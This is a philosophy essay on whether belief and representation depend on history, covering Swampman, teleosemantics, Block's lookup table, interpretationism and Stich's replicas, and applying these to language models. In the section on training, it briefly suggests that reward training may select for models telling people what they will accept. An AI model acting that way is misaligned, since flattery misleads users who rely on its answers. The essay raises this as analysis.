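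Antony's example of the doctor shows that Millikan still has to prove representation depends on ancestry, as the kind *horse* does. Other scientific kinds, such as *gold* and *tumour*, don't. If lightning turned a tree stump into a lump of metal with atomic number 79, the lump would be gold and would behave like any other gold. Swampman's tumour would presumably respond to the same drugs as Davidson's. Every representing creature we know of has ancestors, but that doesn't settle the question, because every tumour we know of also grew in a creature with ancestors.

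### Two laboratories

Richmond agrees with Millikan that we can't learn what representation is by treating Swampman as an example of a representing system. But he thinks we can use Swampman to find out what scientists' explanations rely on. Researchers who study how frogs and toads hunt sometimes show them cardboard cutouts. If the animal still responds, its hunting doesn't depend on the features the cutout lacks. The cutout doesn't have to be real prey for this test to work.

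In Richmond's version, the researcher removes an animal's history instead of a fly's wings. Suppose one cognitive neuroscience laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which of them it has. Both record brain activity, measure reaction times, and build models of how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. Their models include representations, as such models normally do. Richmond finds no way in which the group with Swampman would do worse. If its explanations succeed just as well without a history of selection, then explanations of this type don't rely on one. Teleosemanticists say that we should define representation by its role in science, so by their own standard they should leave history out of the definition.

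Some teleosemanticists would answer that Swampman has a little history by the time he reaches the laboratory, since he will have learned something during his first morning. Richmond replies that we could send him there sooner, before he has learned anything. Richmond also asks why the theory should include evolution if a few minutes of learning can take its place.

A better objection compares Swampman to a forged painting. Suppose one art historian receives an El Greco and another receives a forger's perfect copy. They could describe the colours and composition equally well, and predict equally well how each canvas would age, but the one with the copy would be wrong to call it an El Greco. Similarly, scientists studying Swampman might be wrong to say that he represents the way to the door, even if none of their predictions fail. Richmond can reply that art historians want to know who painted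 a picture, whereas cognitive scientists want to know how a brain finds a door. That seems right about much of cognitive scientists' work, but it is less clearly right when they call a brain state an error, because teleosemanticists use history to say what the state was supposed to do.

Richmond doesn't claim that Swampman has representations. He points out that scientists also model traffic as a fluid, although it isn't one. His argument concerns representation as cognitive science uses the term, so even if it succeeds, belief in the everyday sense might still require a history.

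### The driver and the saxophonist

Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, supports the view that history matters with a different pair of duplicates. Pulse World orbits a star that hits it with a burst of radiation a hundred times a second. Its inhabitants evolved there, and their brains control their tentacled bodies properly only because the pulses keep nudging their neurons. One inhabitant, Paula, is driving on a motorway, surprised to see her exit so soon. On Earth, Edna is playing the saxophone and worrying about squeaks. At one moment between pulses, the inside of Paula's head is exactly like the inside of Edna's.

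Fisher thinks it would be very hard to deny that the two differ mentally. They differ in what they believe and feel, and also in the *type* of attitude they have, since the same brain state goes with surprise in one and fear in the other. Such pulses may break the laws of nature, but he is arguing only that they are conceivable. He concludes more generally that nobody can tell from the inside of a cognitive system alone which tasks it normally performs, "if any". He favours a history-oriented version of teleo-functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the job it is supposed to do. On this version, a brain in the same state that formed by chance in empty space would seem to have no mental features.

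Paula and Edna both have minds, however, so the pair doesn't contrast a thinker with a non-thinker. They also have very different bodies, so someone who holds that belief depends on the whole body, rather than just the head, could accept everything Fisher says about them. And since they differ in their present surroundings as well as their pasts, the pair alone doesn't show that history is what matters. Fisher relies on a further case to choose between these explanations.

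Language models have their own version of Pulse World. A model's weights work only together with a table that assigns a number to every word or piece of a word. If an engineer shuffled the table, the same weights would produce nonsense. But there could be people who used English words in exactly that shuffled way, with "spoon" meaning rain, and the model would talk to them perfectly well. The weights alone therefore don't determine which table is right.

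### Is training the right kind of history?

Language models did not evolve, so *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) observes that a theory based on evolution alone has difficulty explaining how they represent anything. But most teleosemanticists don't rely on evolution alone. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Nicholas Shea's theory that the standard of success for a behaviour comes from whatever stabilised it in the past. On Shea's theory, behaviour can be stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping a single organism or system to persist.

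Training a language model looks like learning from feedback. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The streets were wet after the rain", and the model, shown everything but the last word, gives "rain" a probability p of 0.1. The program measures the error as

**L = −ln p**

which here is about 2.3. It then works out how the error would change if each weight w went up slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

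**new w = old w − step size × (∂L/∂w)**

If p rises to 0.11, the error falls to about 2.2. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The weights end up as they are because of how earlier settings performed, and that is the sort of history Shea has in mind. This process isn't natural selection, though, because no population of rival models competes to leave offspring.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the first and largest stage of training selects a model's weights because they predict words, and so gives the model no function that involves the world. A frog's mechanism for catching flies, by contrast, persisted because it caught flies. Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would probably learn to predict that language very well too.

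A teleosemanticist could reply that a function can have steps. The heart keeps an animal alive *by* pumping blood, and a state inside the model might help it predict the word "rain" *by* tracking rain. A model trained on the artificial language would have no state with this function, because there is no rain for it to track. However, the feedback in training comes only from words. If everyone had written the same sentences about showers that never fell, training would have produced the same weights. So it is hard to explain why the state's function is to track rain and not just talk of rain.

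Grindrod also discusses Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal that later stages of training can supply what the first stage lacks. For example, when people rate a chatbot's answers for truth, training pushes the answers towards matching the world. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content, when models owe their impressive abilities to the first stage.

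This isn't a strong objection. What makes models impressive may not be what gives their states content, and a brief event can matter a great deal to what a thing is. A signature takes two seconds, and without it a contract may be just a sheet of paper. The objection would also lapse for any model that owed most of its abilities to later training. A more serious difficulty is that people reward answers they *think* are true. The training may therefore select for telling people what they will accept. (Whether a history of rewards could also give a system desires is a separate question.)

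Grindrod concludes that these models probably fail the teleosemantic test for mental content, but he thinks they pass Millikan's test for *linguistic* content. On Millikan's account, a word survives because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Sentences that state facts, for instance, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from this lineage of past uses, whatever is in the speaker's mind. Grindrod argues that a language model reproduces a word because of the ways people have used it, so its output belongs to the lineage, unlike a word that an ant happens to trace in the sand. He also excludes a program that chooses each word based only on the one before, because its analysis of past use is too shallow.

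If this is right, the same training history can make a model's words meaningful without giving the model any beliefs. If a person reads "It is raining in Leeds" on a screen and comes to believe it, the sentence has served its function, even if the model that produced it has no such belief.

Davidson requires a history of dealings with things and with other people, rather than a history of selection. A model trained only on text has dealt with dogs only through writers who had met them. Gareth Evans's distinction between *producers* and *consumers* of a name, which Grindrod borrows, fits this case well. Producers meet the person the name belongs to and add to what the community knows about him. Consumers, such as anyone who talks about Aristotle today, only use and pass on what they have received. Human beings are producers of some names and consumers of others, but Grindrod regards language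 models as consumers only.

Models trained on labelled photographs of dogs come closer to meeting Davidson's requirement, since dogs helped to cause the photographs and people supplied the word "dog". They still fall short of triangulation, in which each party responds to the other as well as to the dog. A chatbot comes closer still when a user shows it a photograph and corrects its answer, though the correction usually doesn't change the model's weights.

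### A model that nobody trained

A Swampman made of software is easy to describe. Take a trained model with a billion weights, each stored as 16 bits, and suppose that someone fills another file of the same size by tossing a coin for every bit. The probability that the two files match is

**(1/2)^(16 × 1,000,000,000) = 2^(−16,000,000,000) ≈ 10^(−4,800,000,000)**

That is one chance in a number with about 4.8 billion digits. The match doesn't have to be exact, because small changes to the weights may make little difference to what a model does. But even if only four bits in each weight mattered, the odds would be one in a number with about 1.2 billion digits.

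For practical purposes this never happens, so anyone who finds a working language model on an old disk can be certain that somebody trained it. But the teleosemanticist's claim is about every possible system, and this one is clearly possible. Each toss is an ordinary event and this sequence is as likely as any other, so the case doesn't need strange chemistry or a miraculous bolt of lightning.

A chance duplicate of a trained model may not refute the claim that belief requires a history. It is tempting to credit Swampman with thoughts because everyone agrees that Davidson, whom he duplicates, had them. People don't agree that the trained model has beliefs, and someone who doubts that it does will have the same doubts about its duplicate.

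The duplicate case requires anyone who thinks a trained model has beliefs to say why. If the reason is how the model answers questions, or how its internal states work together, then the chance duplicate must have beliefs too. Someone who thinks the states are beliefs because training gave them their functions must deny that the duplicate has beliefs, although no test of the two files could tell them apart. A probe would pick out the same patterns in both, so on a historical theory its results are evidence of belief only in combination with a fact about how the model came to exist, which is rarely in doubt.

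Davidson thought Swampman would only need time to acquire a history. The chance duplicate of a trained model is in a worse position, because its weights don't change as people use it, even after a thousand conversations about the weather in Leeds. But it might acquire a history if a company noticed that the file gave good answers and kept it for that reason. The file would then persist because of what it does, which is close to one of the processes on Shea's list.

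### Copies inherit a past

A backup of a trained model matches the original because it was copied from it. If one of the original's weights had been different, the corresponding weight in the backup would have been different too. The backup can still seem to have no past, since it is only a few seconds old and has never been trained itself. The coin-tossed file doesn't depend on the trained model in this way, so its match is a coincidence.

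Teleosemanticists already have to allow for inheritance of this kind. A calf embryo's heart has the function of pumping blood before its first beat, because it descends from hearts that pumped blood. By the same reasoning, the copies of one model installed at the bookshop in Leeds and the clinic in Lisbon inherit whatever functions training gave the original. Copying can't add a function that involves the world if training gave the original none.

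The implications of Davidson's view are less clear for copies. Suppose a machine had scanned his body and built the double from the scan. The double would still never have met his friends, so it could not remember them. But it would have the word "house" in its brain because Davidson had dealt with houses, just as a copied model has its weights because the original was trained. If the double's use of the word only has to derive from somebody's having learned it in the right context, then the double means house by "house". If each speaker has to learn the word for itself, then the double means nothing by it until it has spent some time among houses, and the copied model is in the same position however good the original's training was.

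## From a human believer to a machine that matches it

Ruth builds boats and believes that aluminium is light. Suppose a machine matches her in certain respects, and call those respects R. Someone might argue that the machine shares her belief:

1. Ruth believes that aluminium is light.
2. The machine matches Ruth in respects R.
3. Matching a believer in respects R is enough for having the same belief.
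4. So the machine believes that aluminium is light.

This is the sameness argument, and it has the same form for any believer and any belief. The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody is likely to dispute what Ruth believes. So a critic has to deny either that the machine matches her or that such a match is enough. The first is a question about a particular machine. The claim that a match is enough covers every possible pair. It is a supervenience claim about a single belief, where R(x) stands for everything about x in the chosen respects:

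**for all possible x and y, if x believes that p and R(x) = R(y), then y believes that p**

The more R includes, the easier this claim is to defend and the harder it is for a machine to match Ruth. If R included everything about her, the claim would be trivially true, but nothing else would match her.

### Physical and functional copies

Suppose R is physical make-up, and a laboratory assembles a living body that matches Ruth's molecule for molecule. Most people would probably expect the copy to have a mind, though Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. But this version of the argument doesn't apply to computers, because nothing made of silicon matches Ruth physically.

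If Burge is right about Twin Earth, a man with beliefs about aluminium can have an exact physical counterpart there who has none. The two men also match in organisation and behaviour, so even a match in all three respects doesn't guarantee that two believers share every belief.

A defender can repair the argument by adding surroundings and history to R. The machine would then also need the right connection to aluminium, perhaps through people who talk about it. The argument may not need this repair for some beliefs, such as the belief that two plus two is four.

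If R is functional organisation, a computer could in principle match Ruth. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a robot that might seem to show that such a match isn't enough for thought. The robot looks like you, and its head contains a computer with a complete description of your psychology. When someone asks who your favourite philosopher is, the computer works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot says it. A tiny person who speaks only Chinese could do the computer's job with a manual describing your psychology. He could work out which noise you would make without understanding the question or the answer.

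A functionalist can answer that this robot isn't a functional duplicate. Ruth's belief that aluminium is light combines with her wish for a fast boat and leads her to order aluminium. The robot contains only a description of this process. Block himself says in a footnote that the causal relations among the robot's states don't mirror those among ours. He also admits that such examples can mislead. William Lycan pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, it might seem absurd that the bouncing molecules around you had anything to do with experience.

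It is also unclear how closely two systems have to match. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and write for their journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work differently from ours. For example, one species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical code. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians weren't intelligent after all. So a being can think without matching us in fine detail, but it doesn't follow that a rough match is enough.

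### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's best-known example is a machine that matches a thinker only in behaviour. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The view refers to a capacity because people who are paralysed or who prefer to look stupid can still be intelligent. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, so a machine without it would presumably have no beliefs.

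The view is harder to refute than a similar view about pain. An actor can behave exactly as if he were in pain when he isn't, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

Block imagines a large, well-funded team of programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour with one party making only sensible remarks. To give that party a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds those that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

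If the judge asks whether aluminium is light, the machine might answer yes and add that this is why it likes aluminium saucepans. Yet Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but the grandmasters supply the moves, so the games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

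In Block's view, the machine doesn't think because what goes on inside it is too simple. Unlike Davidson's argument, his doesn't depend on history, since he adds that a table that came into existence by accident would be just as unintelligent.

The example needs two additions to refute the claim that a behavioural match is enough for belief. The programmers must write down exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, perhaps with the help of a complete theory of her psychology, and the table must also cover what she would do. Block argues that this is possible because a thinker could have eyes like film cameras, which deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and therefore finitely many sequences of them in a given time, so a big enough table could control a robot.

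Block uses *psychologism* to mean the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, the machine doesn't match a thinker's behaviour, and the example fails.

The machine might seem to differ from a person because its table eventually runs out. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. We could reply that a person would be able to go on forever if she had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, but then we are separating her understanding of language from her memory and moods, which means we are already talking about what goes on inside her.

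### The size of the table

Language models read and write text in word-pieces, which are words or parts of words. Suppose there are 50,000 different pieces and a conversation is 1,000 pieces long, or roughly 750 words. The number of possible sequences is

**50,000^1,000 = 5^1,000 × 10^4,000 ≈ 10^699 × 10^4,000 = 10^4,699**

A large model in 2026 has roughly a trillion (10^12) weights. Even if each weight could hold a whole conversation, the model could store only one in every 10^4,687 possible conversations.

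Most of these sequences are gibberish, and the table needs only the sensible ones. But if just ten pieces could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10^1,000 conversations, and if just two could, there would be about 10^301. Block also describes a machine that needs fewer entries because it stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge writes half the pieces and can write anything, this machine needs about 50,000^500 entries, or 10^2,349. Block's rough estimate for an hour of conversation was 10^1,500, more than the number of particles in the universe.

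So no actual chatbot works like this. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the claim that behaviour is enough for intelligence is about the concept of intelligence. This seems right, so the table tests a philosophical theory and doesn't describe any real system.

One could revise the theory to exclude the table. Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it places a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubts that the condition is enough. A computer might imitate you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could do this for years by solving the same equations repeatedly, but Block thinks it would not be thinking your thoughts.

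So the arithmetic shows that a working chatbot isn't a table, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has beliefs. The model must produce its replies by some much more compact method, and someone has to examine it to find out which. Block mentions one unimpressive possibility, a modest table combined with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him.

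### Does it matter how the machine does it?

Some mental states clearly depend on how a creature does a task, not only on whether it can do it. People with aphantasia report that they have no mental images, yet many of them can judge accurately whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We say that they do the task without images, not that they have an unusual kind of mental image. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, uses this example to distinguish "deep" concepts, such as mental imagery and nausea, from "shallow" ones that are less sensitive to how a system works inside. He thinks belief and desire are fairly shallow.

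If belief is shallow, a machine can share Ruth's beliefs without matching her very closely. Block's table suggests there must be some limit to how much the machine can differ from her, because most people who learn how the table works no longer think it believes anything.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), defends a shallow view of belief, but his surface includes feelings and thoughts as well as behaviour. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. To believe this is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, think less of a friend's taste when she buys a pair, and draw the obvious conclusions. On this view, brain states and low-level architecture don't matter, and history matters only if a creature needs it to have these dispositions. Similarly, anyone who is disposed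 to act and feel like an extravert is an extravert, whatever her brain is like.

Schwitzgebel argues that the surface pattern is what we care about when we ask what people believe. Suppose Trina and Jordan both find plaid dungarees hideous, but we discover that Jordan's mind has a very different architecture and decide to say that he "schmelieves", rather than believes, that they are hideous. We would soon want a third word for what the two friends share, and we would use it far more often than the other two. This shows that a word for the surface pattern would be useful. It is weaker evidence that "belief" is already that word, and Schwitzgebel says only that the pattern is what we meant, or *should* have meant, by "belief".

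On this view, something with no conscious experience is at best a borderline believer, because it has only part of the pattern. Block's table would presumably be an example. Whether a language model can be a full believer then depends on whether it is conscious, and Schwitzgebel doesn't expect researchers to agree about that for a long time.

Meanwhile, he suggests speaking of *belief\**, pronounced with or without the asterisk, which requires no experience. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it

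- consistently says so when someone asks,
- often says so when it is relevant to something else,
- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it, and
- keeps all this up unless it gets evidence to the contrary.

Schwitzgebel thought that models in March 2025 met these conditions for this kind of common knowledge, but not in general. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply, the model first answered iron and gave it the atomic number 27, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. This inconsistency is a fair reason to deny that this model had a belief\* about the matter, but not to deny that later models have one.

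Block's table would meet the conditions if its programmers had built it correctly, because the replies it stores for Aunt Bertha would be at least as steady as her own. So belief\* is useful for predicting what a system will say, but it doesn't capture what people deny when they say that the table believes nothing.

### Belief as a good explanation

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to work out.

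If we say that a friend buys coffee because she wants some, we can also predict that she won't want more after four cups and that she may want it again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will next want coffee. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy, but it predicts nothing, since we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by watching it.

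Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist could make a similar case for language models. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then outputs that Lu teaches students and reads French. We could in principle explain this by the model's weights, but we would learn very little from the calculation. It is much easier to explain it by attributing to the model the belief that Lu is a professor, along with beliefs about what professors do. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself in answer to every question, the explanation would fail, and an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

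Interpretationism supports the claim that a behavioural match is enough for belief, because an explanation that works for Ruth's behaviour should work equally well for anything that behaves the same way. But it also seems to imply that Block's table has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA has beliefs because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. Block's table, however, makes no such mistakes, and nobody could predict its answers by searching 10^2,349 entries. We would do much better by asking what Aunt Bertha believes. An interpretationist must therefore either accept that the table has beliefs or, like Dennett, add a condition on how a system produces its behaviour.

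### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald have another argument that models have beliefs and intentions, one that doesn't assume interpretationism. They start with the opposite view, that a language model is like a photocopier or a library and only passes on what people have written. They think this view can explain how most of a model's text has meaning, because the model got its words and ways of combining them from people.

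The view that a model's words get their meaning from the human text it was trained on has more trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe them. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although the model can't have learned that use from its training text. In a harder task, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until it drew them.

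On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald consider several people who might have supplied this intention:

- **People who rated the model's answers.** A model without this training would probably do the task well enough for its new names to have an equal claim to meaning.
- **The model's builders.** A thermometer can report a temperature nobody has thought of because its maker intended its readings to refer to temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot, and another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
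- **The user.** A program might have produced the request at random, and Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** If a reader's ability to learn something were enough, a frog that croaked a sound like "rain" only on the night before a rainy day would be talking about rain.

If no person supplied the intention, the model may have. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the example is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

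I don't think the evidence is very strong. The replies about builders and users depend on judgements about strange cases, such as a request that nobody wrote, and a sceptic may not share those judgements. When a word processor calls a new document "Untitled 3", the name refers to that document, but we don't suppose the program intended anything. A sceptic could also say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, and that we recognise Robespierre from the description. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply. It means accepting that a name that seems meaningful isn't, but that seems easier to accept than the claim that none of the model's text has meaning.

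### Does interpretation go too far?

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), DeVita objects that interpretationism finds mental states in too many places. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to survey the flat for dust, but DeVita thinks this doesn't describe what is really happening. People evolved to read the minds of other people, whose brains are like their own, and this ability may be misfiring when a chatbot triggers it.

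The point about misfiring is a good reason to distrust a first impression. It is less effective against interpretationism, because interpretationists judge an explanation by how well it works, not by how natural it feels. DeVita also argues that words like "believe" refer to states of minds and brains that AI systems lack. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that ancient people were right about each other's beliefs even though they were badly wrong about biology. So we can't assume that "believe" refers to a kind of brain state, and an interpretationist will deny that it does.

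DeVita would replace talk of belief with "cognitive graphs", diagrams of how a system gets from a question to an answer. In a state that resembles knowledge, the system takes a question about the colour of the sky, finds the relevant information and returns one true answer. In a state that resembles belief, it also attaches a number between 0 and 1 to show how certain it is. The diagrams describe a system neutrally, without the word "believes", but they don't establish when that word would be correct. For example, a website that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain seems to fit the diagram for belief.

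### People who fail the tests

Critics often argue that a model like ChatGPT can't have beliefs because it lacks something that believers need, such as a body, a concept of truth, a model of the world, or any capacity for pleasure. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply to many of these arguments.

One of Cappelen and Dever's replies is that many believers perform badly too. Small children make things up, give irrelevant answers, and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to. Adults remember events that never happened and hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence. Nobody concludes that these children and adults have no minds. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans can't have minds because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

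These examples show that someone can have beliefs without always being consistent or accurate, but not that a believer could fail in all these ways at once. A seat can lack a back, like a stool, or legs, like a beanbag, but it doesn't follow that something with no back, no legs and nowhere to sit is a seat. The child who makes things up also sees, wants things and learns from what happens to her. To argue that a model lacking several of these features has beliefs, we need an example of a believer who lacks the same combination, or some reason to think the combination doesn't matter.

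Cappelen and Dever also criticise the claim that a model is "just" autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but it isn't *just* dyed linen and cotton, because it is also worth a hundred dollars. Shevlin makes a similar point about levels of explanation. A complete account of Ruth's neurons wouldn't show that she has no beliefs, so a complete account of a model's calculations doesn't show that it has none.

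None of this proves that models have beliefs, because defeating an objection to that claim doesn't provide evidence for it. Cappelen and Dever's positive case starts from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers our questions, which is what the critics dispute.

### A presumption in favour of belief

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) take a more cautious position in *Deflating Deflationism*. If you had written to a pen-pal for years and found her knowledgeable, coherent and interested in the conversation, you would reasonably take her to have a mind without ever having met her. Grzankowski and colleagues think a model that gives the same impression should also be presumed to have mental states, at least those such as belief and desire that may not require consciousness, unless further evidence overturns that presumption. They call for more caution about consciousness.

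One way to overturn it is to show that the model's success is fragile. If a student does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, he has probably memorised the answers. Similarly, small changes in wording can make a model fail problems it seemed to understand.

Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a failure may have another cause. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as three pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. The mistake would then be more like one caused by bad eyesight than by bad arithmetic. They also compare some of models' false statements to a well-known effect in human memory. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it.

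A defender of models could misuse this kind of answer to explain away every failure. The answer is convincing only when we can test it. For example, if splitting the word into pieces causes the mistake about "strawberry", a model should do much better when someone types the letters with spaces between them.

The pen-pal comparison also has a weakness. We treat letters as evidence of a mind partly because, until recently, only people could write them. A language model writes like a person because engineers trained it on what people wrote, so its human-sounding writing is weaker evidence of a mind. The presumption may still be a sensible place to start, but modest evidence should be enough to overturn it.

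### A perfect match and a partial one

No existing machine matches Ruth perfectly in make-up, organisation or behaviour, so the sameness argument doesn't apply to any real system, even if a perfect match would be enough for belief. We also can't infer that a model probably shares her belief because it matches her in nine respects out of ten, since the tenth may be one that belief requires. To tell whether it is, we need a theory of which respects matter.

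With such a theory, evidence about a real model could support the conclusion that it has beliefs. How strongly it does so depends on how likely the evidence would be if the model had none:

**odds of belief after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if it believes) / P(evidence if it does not)**

By this measure, a model's statements about itself are weak evidence that it has beliefs. Shevlin observes that people constantly write about their thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on their writing would do the same whether or not it had any. If the chance of such remarks were 0.9 with beliefs and 0.8 without, they would multiply the odds that the model has beliefs by only about 1.1. Models also say plainly false things about themselves. When Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a vending machine business, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a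 blue blazer and a red tie.

A better test would use a fact that nobody has written down. We might tell a model that hull 7 in Ruth's yard is aluminium, then ask in many ways whether it will rust, whether a magnet will stick to it, and whether it weighs less than a steel hull of the same dimensions. Later we could say that the label was wrong and hull 7 is steel, and see whether all the answers change. If the chance of consistent answers were 0.6 for a model with beliefs and 0.1 for a model without them, consistent answers would multiply the odds that the model has beliefs by six.

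These numbers are invented, and the second is hard to estimate because it depends on what else could produce the answers. Block's lookup table would produce them every time. We can rule out the table because it would be too big, but to rule out a clever set of shortcuts we would have to study how the model gets from one answer to the next. Schwitzgebel would need less evidence, at least for belief\*, because on his account steady answers of this kind are part of what belief\* is.

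A machine's actions can provide evidence of belief that its words can't. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that leaves some pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while it is away. If the robot returns to the drawer, finds it empty, asks who moved the pills and starts to search, it is natural to say that it believed they were there. A chatbot that only said where the pills were would give us less evidence, since it couldn't look in the drawer and react to finding it empty.

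The test with hull 7 still couldn't show that the model's belief, if it has one, is about aluminium, because a twin model trained on Twin Earth's writings could give the same answers about a different metal.

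## Using duplicates to set the surroundings aside

Suppose Ruth, the boatbuilder, has an exact counterpart on a planet where boats are made of a different light metal. Burge took such pairs to show that belief depends partly on surroundings. If he is right, the two women have different beliefs about their boats, yet they make the same phone calls, word for word, and cut their metal with the same movements. Other philosophers accept the pairs but suggest that if the surroundings make no difference to how the two women behave, perhaps a science of behaviour should ignore the surroundings.

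### Stich's replica

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) imagined a technology for copying people atom for atom. If such a copy took Ruth's place overnight, it would drive to the yard and greet the staff just as she would have. Whatever explains her behaviour should therefore explain the copy's too. A later version of Stich's reasoning is called the "replacement argument".

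Stich called the rule behind this the principle of psychological autonomy. Under this rule, psychologists may explain behaviour only by properties that supervene on a creature's current, internal physical state, which excludes its past and its surroundings.

Replicas can still differ in some ways we would call psychological. Someone who watched the Watergate hearings on television can remember them, but a copy built years later can only seem to remember them. Stich thought such differences don't help to explain behaviour. If a student writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, her belief explains her answer, whether or not it counts as knowledge. She would have written the same thing if she had got the belief from someone who was only guessing.

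Belief might seem to pass Stich's test, but he argued that a great deal of it fails:

1. Psychology should explain behaviour using only properties that a person shares with every replica.
2. If one person's belief is true and another's is false, they don't have the same belief.
3. A person and a replica can have beliefs that differ in this way.
4. So psychology should not explain behaviour by the property of having such a belief.

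Stich gave several examples to support the third step. He believes he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962. A replica of him made a moment ago would say so too, but it has never tasted any wine. If someone froze Stich, stored him in Iceland for a century or two, and thawed him out unchanged, he would still believe there are many strawberry farms nearby, but he would now be wrong. In his Twin Earth example, one of his ancestors hears in 1700 that lizards dissolve in water and believes it. The ancestor's counterpart hears the same sentence on Twin Earth, where some lizards do dissolve in XYZ.

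The wine and strawberry examples don't depend on any view about the word "water", but they make the second step harder to defend. If two candidates each believe "I will win the election", in a sense they believe the same thing, although they can't both be right. Stich admitted that our ordinary judgements don't settle how to count such beliefs. He defended the second step only for theories that treat a belief as a relation to something that represents the world as being a certain way, such as a proposition.

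Stich didn't conclude that nobody has beliefs. We can still explain why a man runs to the phone by saying that he believes he has won the lottery. But if Stich is right, a scientific psychology won't contain a law about people who believe they have won the lottery, so it can't support that explanation as it stands.

### Do replicas behave alike?

An externalist can reply that replicas don't do the same things. When Oscar says "Bring me some water", he asks for water, whereas his counterpart asks for twater. Similarly, Ruth's replica could sign a contract to sell her boatyard, but it couldn't sell the yard, because it isn't the owner.

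The boatyard case also shows why this reply isn't enough. Property law prevents the replica from selling the yard, and nobody expects psychologists to explain that. The externalist has to show that the difference between asking for water and asking for twater does need a psychological explanation.

In an argument that Egan examines in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Fodor argued that sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they would bring about in any circumstances that the laws of nature allow. Suppose we call every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain dime of Fodor's lies heads up, and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Fodor can change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime, but this doesn't affect what any particle can cause, so physicists have no reason to care. He thought that living near XYZ instead of H2O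 likewise makes no difference to what a thirsty man's mental state can cause.

Egan denies that sciences always classify things this way. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by how each formed. If animals just like pterodactyls evolved from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. She thinks the only trouble with H-particles is that the label explains nothing new.

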